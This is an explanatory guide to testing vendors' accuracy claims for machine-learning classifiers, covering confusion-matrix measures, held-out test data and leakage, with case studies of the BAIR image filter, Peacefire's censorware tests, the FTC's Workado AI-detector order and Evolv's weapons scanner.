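# How to check a vendor's claim that a machine-learning classifier works

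## What an accuracy claim says and what must be true for it to hold

A machine-learning classifier is software that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, using patterns fitted to examples instead of handwritten rules. Examples include spam filters, the products schools buy to spot essays written by AI, the face-matching software police forces run against their photo databases, and screening tools that mark medical scans as suspicious. Vendors tend to advertise them with figures such as "98 percent accurate" or "fewer than 1 percent false positives." Buyers can seldom look inside the product, so they rely heavily on that number. To check it, a buyer has to know what the vendor counted and whether a classifier that does not work could have got the same result.

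### From input to verdict

A classifier usually gives each input a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the software associates the input more strongly with the positive category, which is the category it exists to find, such as spam, AI-written text or weapons. Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which an input is labeled positive. In an example from Google's introductory course on machine learning, one email scores 0.99 and another scores 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

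A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a 90 percent chance only if the model is calibrated, meaning its makers have adjusted its scores to match observed frequencies. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, gives an example in its glossary of a model that assigns certain patients a 20 percent probability of breast cancer. If the calibration is good, about 20 in every 100 of those patients have it.

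The choice of threshold can matter as much as the model, so a figure that a vendor measured at one threshold does not carry over to another. In September 2024 UK police chiefs learned that their face-search system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. DESIblitz, citing the Guardian, reports that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that turned up a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

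The buyer is testing the whole classifier, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) defines as a "trained model and its associated mechanism used to perform classification". The mechanism includes the decision threshold and, in a commercial product, the code that fetches each input and prepares it for the model. The Indian standard reprints the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 unchanged. ISO's draft *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* will replace that specification.

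### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a tester runs a detector of AI-written essays on 1,000 essays of known authorship. AI wrote 100 of them (the positives), and people wrote the other 900 (the negatives). The detector flags 80 of the AI essays and 45 of the human ones.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
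| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right (80 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 93.5 percent). Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags (80 out of 100, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags (45 out of 900, or 5 percent). Some vendors instead give specificity, which is 100 percent minus the false-positive rate, or 95 percent here. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive (80 out of 125, or 64 percent).

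A vendor could truthfully advertise either "93.5 percent accurate" or "only 5 percent false positives" even though students wrote more than a third of the flagged essays without help.

If a program that answers "human" to everything replaced the detector, it would be right about all 900 human essays and wrong about the 100 others, so its accuracy would be 90 percent. The program is useless, but its accuracy rises as positives become rarer. Google's course gives a figure of 99 percent when one item in a hundred is positive. A lecture in Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Correctness and Accuracy* uses the example of 10,000 people, five of whom have cancer; a program that never reports cancer is right 9,995 times.

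For this reason, an accuracy figure needs the always-negative score beside it. The Carnegie Mellon lecture suggests calculating the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removes. Always answering "human" produces 100 errors and the detector produces 65, so the detector removes 35 percent of them, which is much less impressive than its 93.5 percent accuracy. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the categories are roughly similar in size.

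Suppose next that the vendor raises the threshold, and the detector now flags 60 of the AI essays and 9 of the human ones.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, lower threshold | 93.5% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Detector, higher threshold | 95.1% | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| Always "human" | 90% | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Accuracy has gone up, but the detector now misses twice as many AI essays. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Turnitin, which sells such a detector to schools and universities, has publicly chosen to limit false positives. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company does not report AI writing below 20 percent of a paper, tests to keep false positives under 1 percent, and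 accepts that it will miss some AI-written text as a result.

Vendors sometimes confuse these measures. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, has given a false-positive rate of under 1 percent for whole documents and a "sentence-level false positive rate" of around 4 percent. An update from Turnitin explains the 4 percent as the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. That is 100 percent minus precision, whereas a false-positive rate would be the share of human-written sentences that are highlighted. The two can differ widely. In the essay test at the lower threshold, the false-positive rate is 5 percent, but 36 percent of flags are wrong.

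A high score on one measure doesn't show how well a classifier does on another. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition raised 2,077 possible matches in 2024–25, at a threshold of 0.6, and that 2,067 of them were true alerts. That is a precision of 99.5 percent, but calculating the sensitivity would also require knowing how many wanted people walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

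### Why only unseen items count

The makers of a classifier normally divide their labelled examples (examples with a recorded correct answer) into three portions. They use the training data to build the model. They use the tuning data to compare a few trained versions and pick the best settings. They keep back the test data until the end, to estimate how well the finished model performs.

Many engineers call the tuning data "validation data", a usage the FDA avoids because "validation" has a specific meaning in its regulations. A buyer who reads that a product "was validated on 10,000 images" should therefore ask whether the makers tuned it on those images, because a score on tuning data is not a test result.

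A score on the training data is even weaker evidence that a classifier works. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that a flexible enough model can fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. A model fitted to random labels could have a perfect training score but would do no better than guessing on new data, because there was nothing to learn. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* give a much simpler example, in which a fitted straight line never does worse than a constant on its own training data, even if the data are pure noise.

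Tuning inflates accuracy scores more subtly. If fifty versions of a classifier all guess at random on a tuning set of 100 items, half of them positive, they will score 50 percent on average. The best of the fifty will typically score about 61 percent by luck alone, and the makers will keep that version. Its score on fresh items will drop back to 50 percent. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore forbids using any information from the test set to adjust a model's settings, as well as any overlap between test and training data.

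The remaining items form the held-out test set, which the makers did not use to build or tune the classifier. The classifier could not have memorised these items, and nobody selected it for doing well on them. In both respects, they are like the items it will classify after the sale.

### Four conditions behind a reported score

An accuracy score is an average over the items in the test, but the buyer wants to know the average over all the items the classifier will meet in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three requirements for inferring the second from the first: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be random draws from the same population as the future items, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these requirements sometimes suffice, though they often require a larger test. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that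 one failed requirement can leave the conclusion unsupported, even if the others hold.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write about scientific benchmarks, where readers normally know which model ran and that the test images exist. Someone checking a commercial claim cannot assume either. The number of test items determines how far chance could have moved the score. Apart from that, four things must be true for the claim to hold.

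1. The named system produced the verdicts. A high score survives the failure of this condition whenever something better answered in the product's place, such as a person, a more expensive model, or a lookup list (a stored list of known items with ready answers). A careful test report therefore identifies what ran. NPL (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory, names the face-search software in its evaluation for the Home Office down to the version: Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5.

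2. The test items existed, reached the system and had correct labels. If not one of the 1,000 essays had loaded and the detector had answered "human" each time by default, it would still have scored 90 percent. Labels need checking even in well-run tests. At least ten people labelled each picture in ImageNet, the best-known collection of test images, and yet an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite is that about a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label.

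3. The answers could not have come from anywhere but the relevant content of the input. A classifier can score highly without being able to do its job if it met the same items in training, or if some accident of the test gives the answers away. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a set of photographs in which every cat is in high resolution and every dog in low: software can sort them perfectly by resolution and know nothing about animals. The general name for this is leakage, meaning any route by which information about the right answers reaches the classifier in a test but would not in real use.

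4. The items resemble those that the buyer will meet. A classifier can earn its score honestly on the vendor's items and still do badly on the buyer's, because the vendor's were easier or came from somewhere else. The mix matters too: precision falls as positives become rarer, even if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay exactly where they were.

Small differences between two sets of items can break the fourth condition. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original method for collecting pictures as closely as they could. Well-known models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new version. Newer models lost less than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if years of competition had fitted models to the old test pictures. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were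 collected. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a vendor's claim to be better than a competitor may hold up on a buyer's own material even when the advertised percentage does not.

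## An early case: the image filter that did not look at images

In March 1999 Exotrope, a private company in Elmira, New York, introduced BAIR (Basic Artificial Intelligence Routine), a filter meant to keep pornographic pictures off children's screens. Most filters of the time checked web addresses against a list or searched pages for suspicious words. Exotrope said that BAIR evaluated the pictures themselves, so it could catch pornography on sites that weren't on any list. The product won awards. A year later testers gave it pictures whose addresses and filenames contained no clues, and its classifications seemed unrelated to what the pictures showed.

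### Awards and a lookup list

New York's governor, George Pataki, applauded Exotrope's "state-of-the-art technology". McCullagh's 2000 Wired News article, *"Artificial intelligence" filter blocks news -- but not smut*, reports that the download site Tucows gave BAIR five stars and PC Magazine made it an editor's choice. In July 2000 Exotrope's chief executive, Michael Stephani, spoke to the COPA Commission, which Congress had created to study ways to protect children online. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence At The COPA, COPA Commission* reports that he called BAIR 99.8 percent effective and also said it blocked 96 out of 100 pornographic images and one in six general images.

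Those figures are inconsistent. A filter with the last two rates correctly classifies about 96 percent of pornographic pictures and about 83 percent of the others, so its accuracy must lie between 83 and 96 percent, whatever the mix of pictures. The 99.8 percent must therefore be a measure of something else.

Exotrope made a safer claim in the sales text reprinted in HealthyPlace's *The BAIR Filtering System*. It said that BAIR's strictest setting might "overblock" but was "virtually 100% effective" in filtering pornography. The same would be true of a program that blocked every picture on the internet.

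The good reviews may have been due to blocking rules that did not depend on what an image showed. Like its competitors, Exotrope kept a list of forbidden sites, four million of them by Stephani's count. BAIR blocked any image on a listed site and any image with a word like "sex" in its filename, and it also reacted to keywords elsewhere on the page. A reviewer who visited a few well-known pornographic sites would therefore have seen the pictures disappear, even if the software had never examined them.

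Bennett Haselton, founder of the anti-filtering group Peacefire, describes the same weakness in reviews of filters generally in *A Critique of Filtering* (2002). He writes that magazine reviewers usually tried a handful of sites, often from places like Yahoo's pornography categories. Filtering companies filled their lists from the same kinds of places, so any competent product should have blocked all of those sites.

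### Random numbers for filenames

For the Wired News test, a short program picked pictures at random from a database of thousands of pornographic and non-pornographic photographs. The pornographic ones came from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The program then gave each picture a random number as its filename. BAIR had no revealing filename or listed site to rely on, so it had to classify each picture by its content.

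The filter blocked between 90 and 95 percent of the photographs, apparently regardless of their content. About half of those it let through were pornographic. It blocked pictures of Yellowstone, the Baltimore waterfront, Snoopy, vegetables and a Wired News staff meeting, but let through several explicit sex scenes on its most restrictive setting.

Suppose such a filter is given 500 pornographic pictures and 500 others and blocks 92 percent of each group. Its sensitivity is 92 percent, close to what Stephani claimed, but its false-positive rate is also 92 percent. Someone who tested it only on pornography would not see the false positives and could conclude that the filter works.

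The even split among the pictures that passed is a little harder to interpret, because it depends on how much of the database was pornographic. If four-fifths of the photographs had been, an even split would mean that BAIR let ordinary pictures through four times as often as pornographic ones, and so could partly tell them apart. McCullagh does not give the proportions, but the long list of harmless pictures that BAIR blocked makes it unlikely that the filter was useful.

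Exotrope didn't dispute the result. "There's something wrong," said Dave Epler, its operations manager, who blamed a malfunction in the server that evaluated the images and promised a repair within 30 days. He said his own accuracy tests, a month or two earlier, had been perfect. A server malfunction could explain the difference, since a filter that gets no response from its server must still return some default result. But Epler knew of no backup copy of the version that had worked, and he said he could not release the current image-recognition routine even under a nondisclosure agreement, so nobody outside the company could check whether BAIR had ever worked as advertised.

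### Peacefire's hundred pictures

Peacefire ran a smaller test, putting 50 pornographic images from the web and 50 other images at a location previously unknown to the software. All 100 remained accessible. Haselton describes the product only as the one commercial program at the time that claimed to filter images on the fly, but Slashdot identifies it as BAIR.

About a month after the first report, Peacefire tried the same 50 pornographic images again. BAIR now blocked 34 of them. It also blocked 34 of 50 photographs of people's faces.

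| | Pornographic images blocked | Other images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stephani's claim | 96 in 100 | 1 in 6 |
| Peacefire, first test | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Wired News | 90–95% of all images, apparently regardless of content | 90–95% of all images, apparently regardless of content |
| Peacefire, retest | 34 of 50 | 34 of 50 (faces) |

The same program, working the same way in both tests, could not have let through all of Peacefire's pictures and blocked more than nine-tenths of Wired's. It is not clear from the accounts why the results differed. The testers may have used different settings, or the server may have failed in different ways, letting unexamined pictures through in one test and blocking them in the other. Stephani hinted at a failure when he told the commission that Peacefire had published its report on the day his servers went down.

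Slashdot also says that Wired "borrowed" the story from Peacefire, so the two investigations may not have been independent in origin. But their results differ too much to have come from the same data, and they agree on the important point that BAIR treated pornographic and harmless pictures alike.

Haselton overstated his case when he told Wired that the product had "a zero percent accuracy rate". It had zero sensitivity on the first set of 100 pictures, but it correctly passed the 50 harmless ones, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

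In the retest, the filter blocked 34 of 50 pornographic images, but it blocked portraits about as often. Reporting only the 68 percent sensitivity would have made the repair look partly successful. Haselton says the company had made the program count skin-colored pixels and block pictures with many of them, which would explain the blocked portraits.

Faces are a hard test for a filter of that kind, but a fair one, because family photographs are full of them. The result is compatible with Stephani's figure of one in six for general images, because a skin-counting filter would probably block fewer landscapes than portraits. The two numbers don't prove that BAIR was counting skin, because a program that blocked two-thirds of all pictures at random could also have produced them. Testing 50 more pictures, with no people in them, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

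The sensitivity claim held up less well. BAIR missed 16 of the 50 pornographic images, even though Peacefire had reused its old ones and Exotrope had had a month to study any it could identify. In February 2001, Dee tested a later version on whole websites at its highest security level (*Internet Filtering Software Shootout*, 2001). It allowed all ten appropriate sites but blocked only one of ten pornographic ones. Ten sites is a small sample, but a working lookup list of four million sites should have blocked more than one, even without artificial intelligence.

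### The argument that no software could do it

Wired News also asked Dave Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whether BAIR could work as advertised. He didn't think it could. He said a neural network would be unable to tell a woman in a bikini on a sailboat from a naked woman on a sailboat, because the two pictures differ in only a few small details.

Researchers at the time could already sort pictures to some extent by other means. Forsyth (2002), in *Categorization of Images*, describes a program he helped write that looked for long patches of skin arranged like limbs and torsos. It marked about 40 percent of pornographic pictures but often mistook pies for torsos, and was slightly better at finding puddings than naked people. Another group's skin detector could find about 70 percent of pornographic pictures with 4 percent false positives, or about 90 percent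 with 8 percent. Forsyth warns that such figures are hard to compare because each group used different pictures and tended to report favorable experiments. Even so, Stephani's claim of 96 percent sensitivity with one false alarm in six was not absurd on its face.

Developers later used neural networks for the task that Touretzky had ruled out. In 2016 Yahoo released one that gives each image a probability of being pornographic, but offered no guarantee of its accuracy (The Register, 2016). Users of Wolfram's software can now run the same model with a single command, as Wolfram's *"NSFWImage" (Built-in Classifier)* shows. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities.

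Touretzky was right to doubt BAIR, but his argument depended on a prediction about neural networks that turned out to be wrong. The test with random filenames measured what the product did with pictures in June 2000, so its result still holds despite later advances in image recognition.

He also said that no one could work out what was going on without the training data. A buyer may need that data to explain a classifier's mistakes, but can measure them without it. Yahoo's researchers also kept their training images private, but anyone could still run the released model on new pictures.

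### Seventeen errors in 21 blocks, or in 1,000 sites

Peacefire also tested filters that relied mainly on lookup lists. Their makers did not claim that the filters could interpret pictures, but said that people checked the entries. *Cyber Patrol* (National Research Council, 2002), a chapter on one of these products, describes human review as the step that confirms content is inappropriate. In *Written Testimony of David Burt* (2000), Burt, an employee of N2H2, which made the filter BESS, told the COPA Commission that the company's reviewers spent about two minutes on each address.

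Haselton was a known opponent of filters, so if he had drawn sites at random and found many errors, the companies could have accused him of picking the bad ones. To avoid this, he used the first 1,000 active sites in an alphabetical list of dot-com names. He left out names that began with a dash because many pornographic sites had chosen such names to appear at the top of alphabetical listings (Heins, Cho and Feldman, *Internet Filters*, 2006). He later repeated the analysis on 1,000 random names and says that the error rates were within 10 percent of the first ones.

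The table gives the results of *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* (Haselton, 2000) and adds each filter's wrong blocks as a share of all the sites in its test. BESS was tested on a different set of 1,000 sites from the others.

| Filter | Sites blocked | Blocked wrongly | Wrong, as a share of blocks | Wrong, as a share of 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurfWatch | 51 | 42 | 82% | 4.2% |
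| Cyber Patrol | 21 | 17 | 81% | 1.7% |
| SafeServer | 29 | 10 | 34% | 1.0% |
| BESS | 26 | 7 | 27% | 0.7% |
| AOL Parental Controls | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.1% |

Cyber Patrol's maker could have correctly said that it wrongly blocked fewer than 2 percent of sites, even though four out of five of its blocks were mistakes. The blocked sites included those of a locksmith, a janitorial service and a radiator repair business.

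Haselton calls the share of blocks that were wrong a false-positive rate, the same mix-up as in Turnitin's sentence-level figure. He didn't count how many of the 1,000 sites were pornographic, so the true false-positive rates are unknown. They should be close to the figures in the last column if most of the sites were harmless.

Whether the vendors' claims of 99 percent accuracy held up in his tests also depends on the denominator. If they meant that 99 percent of their blocks were correct, Cyber Patrol and SurfWatch fell short by more than chance could explain. If they meant that they handled 99 percent of all sites correctly, BESS could have passed with its seven wrong blocks, provided it let through no more than three pornographic sites. But passing would show little, because a filter that blocked nothing would have handled 98.5 percent of pages correctly if 1.5 percent of web pages were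 pornographic, as an estimate cited by Burt suggests.

Burt preferred to measure errors as a share of all the pages users tried to reach. He cited records from Utah's schools, which used a filter called SmartFilter. Critics of filtering had found 5,601 wrongly blocked pages among the 15,434,442 that users tried to reach, or about 0.04 percent. The same records contain 95,059 blocks, so about 6 percent of the blocks were wrong.

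That is still much lower than 80 percent. The Utah test used a different filter and gave more weight to popular sites, where companies had probably already corrected their worst mistakes. Haselton also expected a lower error rate on popular sites. The Utah records are the better guide to how often a school's pupils will run into wrongly blocked sites, but the dot-com test is more relevant to the owner of an obscure plumbing site.

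Haselton's percentages also depend on his decision to exclude empty pages. According to Heins and colleagues, SurfWatch blocked 147 of the 1,000 sites in all, but he set aside 96 that were "under construction". Cyber Patrol blocked 121, and he set aside 100. Counting those 100 as mistakes would have raised Cyber Patrol's share of wrong blocks from 81 to 97 percent, while counting them as correct would have lowered it to 14 percent. Excluding them was reasonable, since nobody could tell what the sites would contain, but the 81 percent figure covers only about a sixth of the sites Cyber Patrol blocked.

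The companies had an explanation for some of the errors. According to the notes to Haselton's chapter, Bob Schloss asked whether a filter aimed at a pornographic site might also block a hardware shop on the same host. Susan Getgood of Cyber Patrol said that a former bug had allowed this, that Peacefire might have known about it when designing the test, and that Cyber Patrol had fixed it in the versions for schools and libraries. Haselton replied that Cyber Patrol had stated on its own website that a site sharing an address with a blocked site would not necessarily be blocked.

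Whoever was right, customers couldn't reach the shop's site. The bug matters more for Haselton's other conclusion, that nobody had reviewed most of the sites. If one entry for a pornographic site could also block its neighbors, a careful reviewer could have caused dozens of errors without seeing any of the wrongly blocked sites.

Even proving that a filter had blocked a site could be difficult. Haselton's group saved pictures of the blocking messages, though he admits that these are easy to fake. A vendor's answer could also be unreliable. In November 2000 Peacefire reported that Cyber Patrol was blocking the websites of several political candidates, and a company spokesperson directed the journalist Lisa Bowman to an online search page that listed none of them as blocked. Bowman then downloaded the latest version of the list and found that the software did block them, as Heins and colleagues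 recount.

### The thousand sites that BESS got right

Peacefire published its SurfWatch results in August 2000, so the other companies could find out which 1,000 sites it was using. Most seem not to have noticed. In September Haselton tested BESS on a list that extended past the first 1,000 sites, and found errors both within the first 1,000 and beyond them. When he tested it again in October, every error up to site number 965 had disappeared, but the next one, at number 1,196, and all the errors after it remained.

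Haselton concluded that N2H2 had gone through the published 1,000 sites and corrected its list. So he discarded those sites and tested BESS on the second 1,000, which produced the 26 blocks and seven errors in the table. If he had used the original sample, BESS would have appeared to make no mistakes.

He was unsure whether to call this cheating, since the company had only fixed errors in its product, and customers benefited from the fixes. But nobody had corrected the rest of the list, so a perfect score on the first 1,000 names could no longer be used to estimate the product's error rate on the other 22 million or so dot-com sites.

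David Forsyth, who wrote the skin-detection program, objected that such a large difference between a test of 1,000 sites and a test of 2,000 meant that 1,000 was too few. He had a point about the smaller figures, since AOL's error rate rests on five blocked sites and Haselton himself put the range between 5 and 75 percent. But sample size is a poor explanation for what happened to BESS. Haselton had tested the same sites twice, and between September and October the errors disappeared from the part of the list that Peacefire had published but remained in the rest.

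## Reading the claim and the evidence the vendor offers

Peacefire and Wired News had to build their own tests to find out what BAIR did. A buyer can often learn a lot with less effort by working out exactly what a vendor is claiming and asking for the evidence. In two recent US cases, evidence against a claim already existed while the vendor was advertising it. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although the underlying model's developers had published much lower figures for ordinary writing. Evolv promoted its weapons scanners with a test score but kept the full report private, and that report recorded missed guns and knives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, took action against both companies.

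### Turning a slogan into a testable claim

In October 2023 Workado, then called Content at Scale, told visitors to its website that its detector could "predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated". The advertisement is among the exhibits in the FTC's *Complaint*. The number is precise, but the claim was too incomplete to test. The right-hand column below gives one of many ways to complete it.

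| | Workado's advertisement | A version someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "98.3% accuracy" | Flags at least 98 of every 100 AI-written texts and at most 2 of every 100 human ones |
| Input | "your content" | English marketing articles of 500 to 1,500 words, with the AI-written ones split equally between GPT-4, Claude and Bard |
| Threshold | None given | An AI probability above 50 percent for the whole text counts as a flag |
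| Version | "now" | The version on sale on October 3, 2023 |
| Alternative | None given | An experienced editor reading the same texts |

The threshold needs particular care here because the detector reported an overall probability and also colored each sentence red, orange or green. A tester would have to decide whether orange counts as a flag, and a score for whole articles would not apply to single sentences.

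The last row is easy to forget. The NHS buyer's guide *Does this product perform in line with the manufacturer’s claims* advises health services to compare a product with what it will replace, or with the people whose decisions it will support. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI-written articles is a poor purchase if an editor already catches 90 percent of them.

The guide also recommends AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a buyer will run the product at one threshold, where two products with the same AUC can make very different mistakes. A vendor that quotes an AUC should therefore also give the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold it recommends.

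Some claims are worded so that an error doesn't count as a failure. Workado boasted that its detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". The vendor can then excuse any false positive by saying that the text sounded robotic. A tester has to get the vendor to agree beforehand that flagging a human-written text is an error.

### What was behind Workado's 98 percent

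Workado's detector used a model that, according to the FTC, students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use, under the name RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised the detector as trained on "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more" and charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

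The students tested their model on datasets they had not used for training and published the results for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two. The FTC alleges that Workado relied only on the academic results and never tested the detector on the marketing copy its customers were likely to submit.

| Figure | What it measures | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy, as advertised | Academic |
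| 74.5% | Accuracy (the students' best result) | Non-academic, by people and AI |
| 53.2% | Sensitivity | Non-academic, by AI |

The students may well have measured the 98.3 percent correctly. The complaint criticizes Workado for applying their result to a different kind of writing and to text from other AI models, and does not suggest that the test itself was faulty.

The last figure, 53.2 percent, is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and doesn't measure how it handled human-written ones. The FTC was less careful about this in its publicity. In a news release of April 2025, it gave the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53 percent, and one of its directors said that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

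We can estimate that from the other figure. Suppose the students used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and that both results come from the same test. Accuracy is then the average of the two success rates, so the model must have classified about 95.8 percent of the human texts correctly (the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5). Its false-positive rate would be about 4 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

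The comparison with a coin is fairer for the marketers among Workado's customers, who used the detector to find out whether other people's software would recognize their AI-written copy. They submitted mostly AI text, so they needed to know the detector's sensitivity, and it missed nearly half of AI text.

If only one text in ten were AI-written, the detector would be right about 91.5 percent of the time by the same estimates, barely more than the 90 percent it would get by always answering "human".

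A customer who learned which model Workado was using could have discovered the problem by looking up the students' results, without running any tests. Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

### What the FTC means by competent and reliable evidence

The FTC finalized its order against Workado on August 21, 2025. The *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that the claims are true. Workado must have that evidence when it first makes a claim and whenever it repeats the claim.

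The order's definition covers tests, studies and other evidence based on professional expertise in the field. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, and the profession must generally accept that kind of evidence as accurate and reliable. Where professionals would expect scientific evidence, only tests, analyses, research or studies count.

The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" when considered alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence, so a company cannot pick out one good result and ignore the rest. Workado's 98.3 percent claim would have failed this requirement because the students had also published worse results.

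"Timeliness" does not appear in the otherwise similar standard that the FTC agreed on with Evolv in 2024. Adding it makes sense for AI-text detectors, because a test on one year's chatbots is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the next year's.

The order sets no minimum accuracy or number of test items, and it doesn't require an outside tester, so a vendor's own test can meet the standard. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, supported the case against Workado and, according to the FTC's reply, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC agreed that evidence "can include independent testing" but declined to require it because it thought the order was already strong enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), told its clients that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

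Customers also cannot count on finding the evidence on Workado's website. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one by title. Workado must keep its evidence and show it to the FTC on request, but customers have to ask for it.

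The order binds only Workado, but its list of records is useful to anyone buying a classifier. For every test it relies on, Workado must keep:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures;
- the test data, with documents on their sources and the share of items in each category;
- an account of how it processed the test data, and whether it processed the training data in the same way;
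- documents on how it avoided overlap between training and test data;
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses;
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices (tables of right and wrong verdicts for each category).

Workado must also keep any studies, complaints or other evidence that cast doubt on its claims. Breaking the order could cost it up to $53,088 per violation.

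### What to ask for, and what a refusal means

A buyer can turn those records into a short list of requests. A vendor sometimes has good reasons to refuse a request, so the right conclusion depends on what the vendor is withholding.

| Request | What the buyer can check with it | What a refusal may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level results: the score, verdict and correct answer for every test item | The vendor's arithmetic, results at other thresholds, and errors in particular groups | The vendor may be protecting private data or saving the items for future tests. It could still supply the scores and labels without the items. |
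| Description of the test set: sources, dates and mix of categories | Whether the items resemble the buyer's own | There is seldom a need to keep a general description secret. Without one, the buyer cannot apply the score to its own material. |
| Labelling method: who decided the correct answers, and how | Whether the "correct" answers are correct | A vendor that bought or downloaded the data may not know. The labels could still be good, but the buyer has no way to tell. |
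| Exclusions: how many items the testers left out, and why | Whether the score omits difficult cases or failures | The number alone rarely reveals anything confidential. A refusal doesn't show that the vendor hid failures, but it leaves the possibility open. |
| Version and settings | Whether the vendor tested what it is selling | The vendor may change an online product often and keep no old versions. The score then describes a past product. |
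| Who paid, set the criteria and approved the report | Who could have influenced the result | The price may be confidential. The existence of a payment should not be. |
| Other tests, including unfavorable ones | Whether the vendor chose its best result | A vendor may owe confidentiality to other customers. It can still state in writing whether it knows of contrary results. |

A vendor can change a classifier's score by excluding some cases, even if every verdict stays the same. Suppose a detector gets 855 of 1,000 essays right and 45 wrong, and answers "unsure" for the other 100. If the vendor leaves out the unsure cases, it can report 95 percent accuracy. But a school that has to decide about every essay gets a correct answer for only 85.5 percent of them.

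If a vendor refuses most of these requests, a buyer can still ask for the four counts behind the headline figure: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These counts contain no personal data and reveal nothing about how the model works, and the buyer can use them to calculate every measure in the essay example. A vendor that won't supply them may still have a good product, but the buyer has no more reason than before to believe the advertised figure.

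Anyone the vendor names as a tester is also worth contacting. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv had cited tests by Metrix NDT, which told the BBC that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system". Metrix had carried out tests but said that judging the results was outside its remit. BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story* reports that Evolv had also falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology.

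### Two reports on one weapons scanner

Evolv's main product, Express, is a walk-through scanner used at the entrances of schools, stadiums and other venues. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. The software is supposed to distinguish weapons from phones and keys, so visitors do not have to empty their pockets. In 2021 Evolv's chief executive said it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

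Evolv had refused to let IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, test the scanner. In October 2021 the company let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, test it at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 published a report in March 2022 with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv welcomed this as "third party validation" from a "trusted, fully independent third party".

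The published report had 25 pages, but a 52-page version became public that autumn after the university released it to IPVM by mistake. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that, in the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but missed small handguns on two passes, and detected only 58 percent of knives. BBC News reports 24 passes with large knives, so the scanner must have missed the knife on ten of them. It scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, and the evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

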